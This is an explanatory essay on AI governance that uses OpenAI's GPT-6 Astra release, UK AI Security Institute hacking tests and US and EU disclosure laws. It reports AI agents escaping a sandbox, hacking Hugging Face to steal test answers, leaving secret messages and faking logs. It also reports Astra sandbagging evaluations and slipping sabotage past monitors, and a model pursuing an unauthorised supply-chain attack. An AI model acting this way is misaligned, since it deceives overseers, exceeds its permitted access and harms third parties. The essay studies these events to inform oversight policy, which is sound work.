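# Transparency, Assurance and Norms as Principles for Governing AI When Actors Are Unpredictable

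## The three principles and where they come from

Governments and companies make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing who will misuse it, which systems will fail or how far the harm will spread. Some proposals for governing AI are meant to work without that knowledge, and they rely on three principles. Transparency concerns what outsiders can see of a developer's conduct, assurance concerns how far they can check the developer's claims, and norms are what developers and states have come to expect of one another.

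Transparency means making information about an AI system or its developer available to someone outside the developer. Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a claim about a system or organisation, through evidence and argument they can check. A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave, which most such actors follow partly because others do. Most of the debate concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of them, and each principle applies to its release of a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

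### A release, and the people who had to judge it

Two days before the launch, OpenAI posted *Path to Astra* (2026), which said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level. OpenAI also said that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit release.

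The evidence for both claims came largely from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test was contaminated, so it built a new one from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. On safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that the model didn't refuse would still have to get past the filters and monitoring around it.

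A rival developer, a regulator and the public each have a reason to ask whether OpenAI's claims are true. The rival has to decide whether to hold back its own models, so it wants to know whether OpenAI really held back Astra. OpenAI said it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. A competitor cannot easily confirm a pause inside another company's data centres. The regulator needs to know whether OpenAI has done what it promised. The public knows the least, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that all paying ChatGPT users would get access within days, and anyone's computer could be a target if somebody misused the model.

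Transparency gives all of them documents to read, mainly the system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, false statements and deception of users, among other topics. Passages that count against the company are the most useful to a sceptic. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra puts less incriminating material there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past them too. An outsider would have struggled to discover this without OpenAI's help.

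Disclosure also lets outsiders notice what is missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for "loss of control" dangers. No court has settled the allegation, but the group could make it only because the commitment was public.

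Transparency cannot show readers whether the published numbers are right. One of OpenAI's tests set bait for the models to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when their assigned task was too hard. OpenAI first reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, but the launch page gives 48% for what looks like the same comparison. Astra's figure is zero in both. There may well be an ordinary explanation for the difference, such as a revised test, but readers cannot determine it from the two figures alone.

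Assurance means that someone other than the developer checks its claims. In December the AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government, published results from a test of Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the target as a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed and in which the testers had planted no way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and Sol never did (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). So nobody now has to take OpenAI's word that Astra is very good at hacking. But the results came three months after the launch. The institute also switched off the safeguards for the test, so the results don't show whether they work, which is the claim the public depends on.

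Some outside checks did come earlier. The system card has sections on evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, which examined Astra's alignment, roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding such work, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

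Norms affect what happens next time and at other companies. OpenAI set the threshold that Astra crossed and decided what crossing it required. If every frontier developer expected the others to submit such models to outside testing before release, a company that skipped the step would have to explain why, and a company that took it would have less reason to fear falling behind. There are early signs of such a norm. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The talks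 have not yet established a norm, and no company has had to follow this one when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

Astra is in one respect easier to govern than an open-weight model. Customers reach it through services that OpenAI can monitor, so the company can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. The developer can publish a system card and invite auditors in, but cannot recall the copies, and anyone with a copy can try to train the safeguards out of it.

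### Older fields behind the principles

No founding text seems to have put the three principles together. They came to AI policy from several fields, of which nuclear policy is the most familiar. States without nuclear weapons that join the non-proliferation treaty let inspectors account for their nuclear material and verify that none has gone to an unknown use. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes this arrangement in a paper that accompanies the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nuclear rivals also developed confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notifications, to reduce each other's fears about their intentions. The section on rival states discusses how well any of this carries over to AI.

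Safety engineers contributed the practice of requiring builders to argue that a system is safe before it operates, and terms for describing how safe is safe enough. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) offers AI developers one of the engineers' standard tests, which is to accept a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It also recommends defining risk thresholds so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI's "Critical" level does not quite meet this standard, since two competent people could disagree about how many hardened systems count as "many".

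The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. A company draws up its accounts, an outside accountant examines them against a public standard, and investors can then rely on them without seeing the ledgers. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies the idea to AI, describing assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. In the Astra case, measuring would be the count of refused jailbreaks, evaluating would be the judgement that the safeguards suffice, and communicating would be the system card. The guide says evaluation needs an agreed standard, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Much of what is called AI assurance still lacks such standards, so by this test it is advice.

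Since 2021, British officials have tried to encourage a market in AI assurance, modelled on the country's cyber security industry. In 2023 the government set out five principles for regulators, including transparency and safety, and treated assurance as a way to show that a system meets them. It also founded the institute that later tested Astra. According to *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, some assurance techniques already worked for narrow applications of AI, but assurance for large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, was at an early stage.

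### The February 2026 roundtable

The closest thing to a joint statement of the approach came out of a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945, held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and that also funded the event. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy discussed what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age and how AI might affect nuclear risk.

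They were sceptical that anyone could build a full counterpart to the nuclear non-proliferation regime for AI. States developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private firms lead AI research and sell the results. Several speakers thought small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments and regular meetings of experts were more plausible places to start. They also saw a domestic gap in understanding between policymakers, who often do not understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers, who often do not understand how nuclear commands work in a crisis.

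The Federation of American Scientists drew five policy options from the discussion, and three of them correspond closely to the principles here. A testing, evaluation and assurance regime would examine AI in nuclear-related systems for false alarms, resistance to manipulation and how well human operators and the machine perform together. Information-sharing channels would connect government, developers, national laboratories and the military, and would include arrangements for reporting incidents. Governments, laboratories and companies would build norms and confidence step by step, beginning with red lines around especially dangerous uses, "rather than waiting for a single comprehensive institution". The other two options would keep AI from having launch authority and direct its early use towards lower-risk jobs such as maintenance.

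This is one narrow statement of the approach. It concerns AI in nuclear systems, and the federation offered the options for discussion without claiming that any participant endorsed them. It also warned against assuming that general AI assurance frameworks would work in nuclear settings, where the bar for reliability is likely to be much higher. The nuclear options, in turn, may not work for chatbots or coding agents.

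Three months later, the Federation of American Scientists widened the argument in *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people and also covers biology, cyber operations and military AI. It starts from the premise that government agencies must be able to evaluate claims about AI "without relying entirely on private-sector assurances". The short version for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), recommends policies that perform well across a range of possible futures, because experts disagree about which future is coming. The three principles rest on the same reasoning, although the federation takes a broader approach, also putting money and effort into defence and recovery.

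Governments have meanwhile begun to converge a little without any such institution. Examples in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, include frontier-risk frameworks published in China and the United Arab Emirates and new laws in Brazil and South Korea.

### The main alternatives

Transparency, assurance and norms compete for attention with at least five other approaches.

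- **Licensing** would forbid a developer to release, or perhaps even to train, a powerful model without a government's permission. After OpenAI cancelled the next version of Astra over poor alignment results, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision and objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a comprehensive federal oversight regime for frontier models, a close relative of licensing.
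- **Limits on access** keep advanced chips, or the most dangerous functions of a model, away from people who might misuse them. The United States restricts exports of critical computing equipment, and OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.
- **Liability** makes developers pay for the harm they cause, in the hope that the prospect will make them careful. Participants at the February roundtable wanted the US government to rely on existing corporate and tort law as one avenue.
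- **Deterrence** threatens a response so costly that an adversary decides against attacking. Panda counts it among the things that have made life with nuclear weapons more manageable, together with verification, alliances and arms control.
- **Resilience** reduces the damage when prevention fails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reacted to the Astra tests by telling organisations to reassess theirs, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported.

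Few people who work on the subject would pick only one approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends layering several methods, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Several of the alternatives also need the three principles to work. A licensing office has to judge an applicant's evidence, and a court hearing a liability claim has to find out what the developer knew. Resilience depends on them least, because a hospital can keep offline backups whether or not AI companies tell the truth.

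## What unpredictable actors and nonlinear threats mean

An unpredictable actor is a person, firm, state or AI system whose aims, abilities or responses nobody can forecast well enough to design rules around them. A nonlinear threat is one whose harm is out of proportion to its cause. Either can occur without the other, since a careful company can cause an enormous accident and an erratic thief may only ever do minor harm. For much of AI, these two conditions make it impossible for a regulator to write a rule for each case, because that would require knowing which companies would cut corners and how much damage each shortcut would do.

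### Four sources of unpredictability

An actor may be unpredictable because outsiders don't know what it wants or what it is able to do. It may also drop commitments that a forecast relied on, or respond to penalties and rewards in ways that don't match what it stands to lose or gain. These problems need different remedies, because an inspection may show what an actor can do without showing what it intends to do.

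A lone attacker's aims usually stay hidden until the attack. Abilities used to be easier to guess, because few individuals could take over a company's network, but they now depend on which AI model the attacker can get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. If the 2026 lag held, anyone could download a model with the skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027, although AISI warned that the figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. Commitments hardly matter here, since a lone attacker has made none. A thief will probably give up on a well-defended target, but someone seeking revenge may not.

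A company in a race is easier to predict because it wants to sell products and stay ahead of its rivals, and it usually responds to costs. Its models' abilities are harder to forecast, even for the company itself. Before Astra's release, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out the model reaching its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A company's commitments are also weak evidence of what it will do, because a promise that was easy to keep while it led becomes hard once a rival catches up. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies redesign their products around the rules, for example by splitting a system into parts that each fall below a regulatory threshold. This is a rational response to costs, but it defeats a rule that assumes the product will stay the same.

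Rival states hide their aims and abilities, and a new leader can abandon an old commitment. Deterrence also requires a state to weigh threatened consequences roughly as its opponent expects. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox doubted that experts could forecast such actors, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert judgements about what other nations and leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. That finding is too pessimistic as a general rule, because some people in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments did much better than chance on questions about the coming year. Brown and Cox's stronger example is a US military project to predict crises, which could nearly reach its targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision with a crude model that relied largely on each country's recent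 past. Such a model can score well even if it misses the start and end of every conflict.

AI systems are hard to predict on all four counts. Developers train a model towards certain aims but cannot directly observe which aims it has acquired, and models sometimes behave differently when tested. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Good behaviour in one version does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, and in AISI's simulations Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Fines and prison sentences also do not deter a program.

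Some of these actors can also read a forecast and act on it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical case in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which will probably fail. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks that the experts ranked most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might copy the experts' first choice, and then any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct. Earthquakes don't respond to forecasts, so methods that work for predicting them can fail here.

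### Thresholds, feedback and cascades

A threat is linear if doubling its cause doubles the harm. A threshold makes a threat nonlinear because a small increase beyond that point changes the outcome completely, as when a river rises the last few centimetres and overflows its bank. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues note in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that researchers dispute whether these jumps are real.

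Feedback occurs when an effect influences its own cause. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices feed into the next predictions. Errors can build up in the same way when developers train new models on text generated by older models. Feedback can also reduce harm. If a wave of AI-assisted attacks pushes software companies to fix flaws faster, later attacks become harder.

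In a cascade, one failure causes others. A power cut can take down the internet connections that help run the grid, which causes more power cuts. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure then leads to R more, those lead to R², and so on, and the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), provided that R is below 1.

When R is 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100, so the last 10% increase in R multiplies the expected total by ten. Once R reaches 1, the expected total has no limit, so the cascade can continue until everything that can fail has failed.

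Small errors in measuring R therefore matter a great deal. An inspector who estimates R at 0.9 when it is 0.95 will expect an average of 10 failures per cascade instead of 20. Past incidents may also be a poor guide. If each failure triggers others at random and independently (following a Poisson distribution), about 41% of cascades with an R of 0.9 stop at the first failure, although the average cascade has 10 failures. A regulator could see several harmless incidents in a row and wrongly conclude that the system was robust.

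By the same arithmetic, lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents 90 of the expected 100 failures, even if nobody knows where the first one will occur. Cutting connections is one way to lower R, and Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems in closed settings to pose less severe risks. The model is crude because it gives every failure the same R and ignores repairs. It also leaves out failures with a common cause. If thousands of organisations build on one AI model, a single defect can affect them all without spreading from one to another.

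### The risk formula and its critics

Security agencies often estimate danger with a short formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The probabilistic version of the risk formula defines threat as the chance that somebody attacks, vulnerability as the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence as the harm if it does. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes one such method, which owners of American infrastructure can use to choose protective measures. The Federation of American Scientists organised *Converging Risks* around the same formula but defined the terms more broadly, counting weak institutions as vulnerabilities.

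*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. Suppose that threat and vulnerability are each either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds, and that a successful attack would kill 100 people. Both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 25 expected deaths, which is correct if the two are independent. If they are always high together and low together, the expected toll is 81 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 41, so analysts who multiplied perfect estimates of each average would still understate the expected toll by 16 deaths.

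AI gives some reason to expect the higher figure. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may affect all three parts at once. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI lets attackers find and exploit, at a new scale, flaws that organisations have put up with for years. More people can attack, and each finds more ways in. But defenders use the same tools, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. If vulnerability always fell when threat rose, the expected toll in the example would be only 9.

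An analyst can repair this part of the formula by multiplying within each scenario and then averaging. Cox's other objections are harder to fix. The risks of separate targets do not simply add up, and ranking targets by score does not identify the best way to spend a defence budget. The terms are also ambiguous. Brown and Cox point out that an attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula leaves out. A patient attacker waits for a day when success is nearly certain.

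Cox proposed that the defender work out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence before choosing one. This accounts for opponents who adapt, but it works less well when an actor's aims and abilities are unknown, because the defender cannot tell which reply the attacker would find best.

### A step change in hacking ability

AISI saw both conditions when it tested AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was weakly defended and had nobody watching for intruders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon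 did about as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

In AISI's December results, both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never got in. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives the British government's reaction in its title.

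AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and other test conditions also favoured them. The network had automated protection but no security team, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further gaps, including a Windows defence that the testers had turned off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the models had no passwords but, according to AISI, effectively started with a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a fairly secure network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can gain one. It provides no evidence that they could evade a competent security team.

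It is also good evidence about forecasting, because AISI's specialists were extrapolating their own measurements a few months ahead. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI also tracked the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means almost threefold growth and the second almost sixfold. Newer models then beat the revised trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

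Whether the models really jumped depends partly on the measure. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, shows a more gradual change from Sol to Astra. Success on its hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, called "elite".

The two sets of results are compatible because a long attack matters to the victim only if it is finished, which creates a threshold. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finishes the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability per step turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

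### The argument for relying less on forecasts

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, concluded from failures like these that long-range predictions about national security would keep failing however carefully people made them. He argued that planners should prepare for this, which they could do by delaying some decisions, buying equipment that adapts to different uses and building more things for the short term.

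The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a related problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before it has enough evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but if it waits, the harm may already have happened. LaForge and colleagues connect this to the older Collingridge dilemma, in which a society understands a technology's dangers only once it depends on the technology too heavily to change course.

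Nonlinearity makes waiting more harmful. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic. Closing borders during a pandemic does the most good early on, when officials know the least. The case for such a drastic measure can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the disease has spread too far. The comparison is useful but one-sided, since epidemiologists who recommended border closures could draw on experience of many earlier pandemics, and there is no such experience of AI catastrophes.

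Brown and Cox offer a more exact argument for hedging. An attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against B, cutting its toll to 100,000, or spread the budget and cut the toll of both to 200,000. The obvious forecast is that the attacker will choose B. But the attacker may be able to research the plans first and drop one that won't work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

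| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Defend heavily against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can defend against both, which has the smaller worst case. But if the simple forecast was right, spreading the budget doubles the expected deaths.

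Proposals for transparency, assurance and norms in AI rest on similar reasoning. A duty to report serious incidents is useful whether a criminal, a careless company or the model itself caused them. An outside test can reveal an ability that nobody predicted, as AISI's did. These measures still need some forecasting, because lawmakers have to specify which companies and dangers a disclosure law covers, and AISI had to guess what a difficult network would look like. The argument also supports backups and faster repairs at least as strongly as it supports the three principles.

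### The "normal technology" reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is as unmanageable as all this implies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and other inventions that changed the world over decades, because people and institutions took that long to adopt them. They argue that rebuilding a hospital or a factory around a new method takes longer than inventing it. Society would therefore have time to notice and correct problems, so drastic measures against speculative dangers would probably do more harm than good.

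Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. This version is harder to refute with a test like Zero Energy because it allows for rapid gains in AI's abilities.

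Events in 2026 partly support them. In September, five months after Mythos Preview's result, British officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC had seen such a rise since September, but had found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Attackers were using familiar methods faster and more cheaply against organisations that had neglected basic security work, which would have stopped many of the attacks.

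But slow adoption protects society only if attackers are slow as well. A criminal can start using a new model the day it appears, whereas a hospital has to test it, pay for it and train its staff. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warns in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring may therefore increase attackers' advantage in hacking. Their argument is stronger for harms that require many institutions to change how they work, such as mass unemployment.

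Another complaint is that "nonlinear" can excuse almost any policy. An official can argue for acting because a small cause might have enormous effects, or for waiting because an intervention might. Some writers on complexity acknowledge this problem. Paz concedes that people often use "complexity" as little more than a label for difficulty, and LaForge and colleagues ask whether thinking in these terms yields any specific tools. Their own suggestions include an international observatory with a database of AI incidents, which is concrete, and "elasticity" in institutions, which is vague. Kolt and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act allows changes to its list of high-risk uses but doesn't make clear what information would prompt a change. They defend some of this openness because rules that try to anticipate everything also fail.

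The complaint is fair when a proposal uses the word without explaining it. It is weaker when a policymaker names the mechanism and says what observation would trigger a response. A health regulator worried about cascades could require hospitals that share an AI model to show that they can work without it for a day. A government worried about open-weight hacking tools could announce now what it will do when one of them first solves Zero Energy, without having to predict when that will happen.

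## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and with what effect

A government that names a trigger in advance still has to find out when a model reaches it. AISI could do that for hacking by running its own tests. But only the developer has the evidence on many other questions, such as what data it trained a model on or what its staff do with an unreleased model. Outsiders learn the answer if the company chooses to tell them, a law compels it to, or an employee speaks up.

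### Who learns what

Developers can disclose information to the public, a regulator, vetted experts or a rival. Public disclosure lets people compare a company's conduct with its promises, but attackers can read it too. A regulator can keep information confidential and take a company to court, but it may lack the staff to understand what it receives. Vetted experts have the skills, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. A rival can learn from the developer's accidents, but may also copy its methods. States have their own reasons for hiding capabilities from one another, which the section on rival states covers.

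What is disclosed matters as much as who receives it. A disclosure may cover a model's abilities and defects, the data and computing power used to train it, the company's safety practices, an incident, or the company's internal use of a model. A company could publish every test result for the model it sells without mentioning the stronger one its engineers use. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, ask for transparency about the assurance process as well as the system. For example, someone who reads that a model passed a safety test would also want to know who chose the test.

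A system card covers one model, and the company usually publishes it when it releases the model. A safety framework covers the whole company. The company writes it in advance to explain which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reports describe what went wrong, and often go only to a regulator. Whistleblower channels let employees disclose what the company has withheld.

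Critics have already used a published framework to assess a company's models. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted outsiders who compared the company's account with the definition of "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework and thought the models had met it. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. Weeks later, it placed Astra at the Critical level.

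### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. An analysis for the California Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". Legislators had left out an earlier bill's requirement that developers hire auditors. The section on who appoints and pays auditors discusses this requirement.

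The bill reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use.

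With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. The developer can publish this summary in a system card. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

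New York's RAISE Act shares much of this wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than SB 53 in several places. Companies must describe their safety practices "in detail", and the state must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use reports. Large developers must also register, name their major owners and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may add reporting rules without new legislation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office had opened registration by mid-November, when the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit.

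The European Union's AI Act directs more of its disclosures to regulators and business customers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also publish a summary of their training content, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026, so its enforcement record is at most four months long.

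| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU general-purpose AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
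| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws may not last in their present form. In March the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would set its own disclosure requirements for leading models, as the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reported in July. As of September, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

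### A break-in that no law made public

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53's incident rules. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models had carried it out. OpenAI had given AI agents a hacking test inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

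*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these events with California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois also use. Three of its four categories require actual harm on a scale that the break-in did not reach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the first two of these conditions but probably not the last. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a California emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

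Evidence of deception grew stronger afterwards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with access granted by OpenAI and reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state had therefore taken its position before an important fact became public. Arnold and Llerena had already identified the underlying flaw in the law. A company has to file a report only if an event involved deception or a greater risk, but officials may need that report to judge whether it did.

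A report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice the escape and whether it had missed earlier warnings. They would also make companies report unexpected abilities and security failures before anyone is seriously harmed. In an emergency, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

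The public sees less than the state does. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and is not required to publish an anonymised summary of them until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the break-in.

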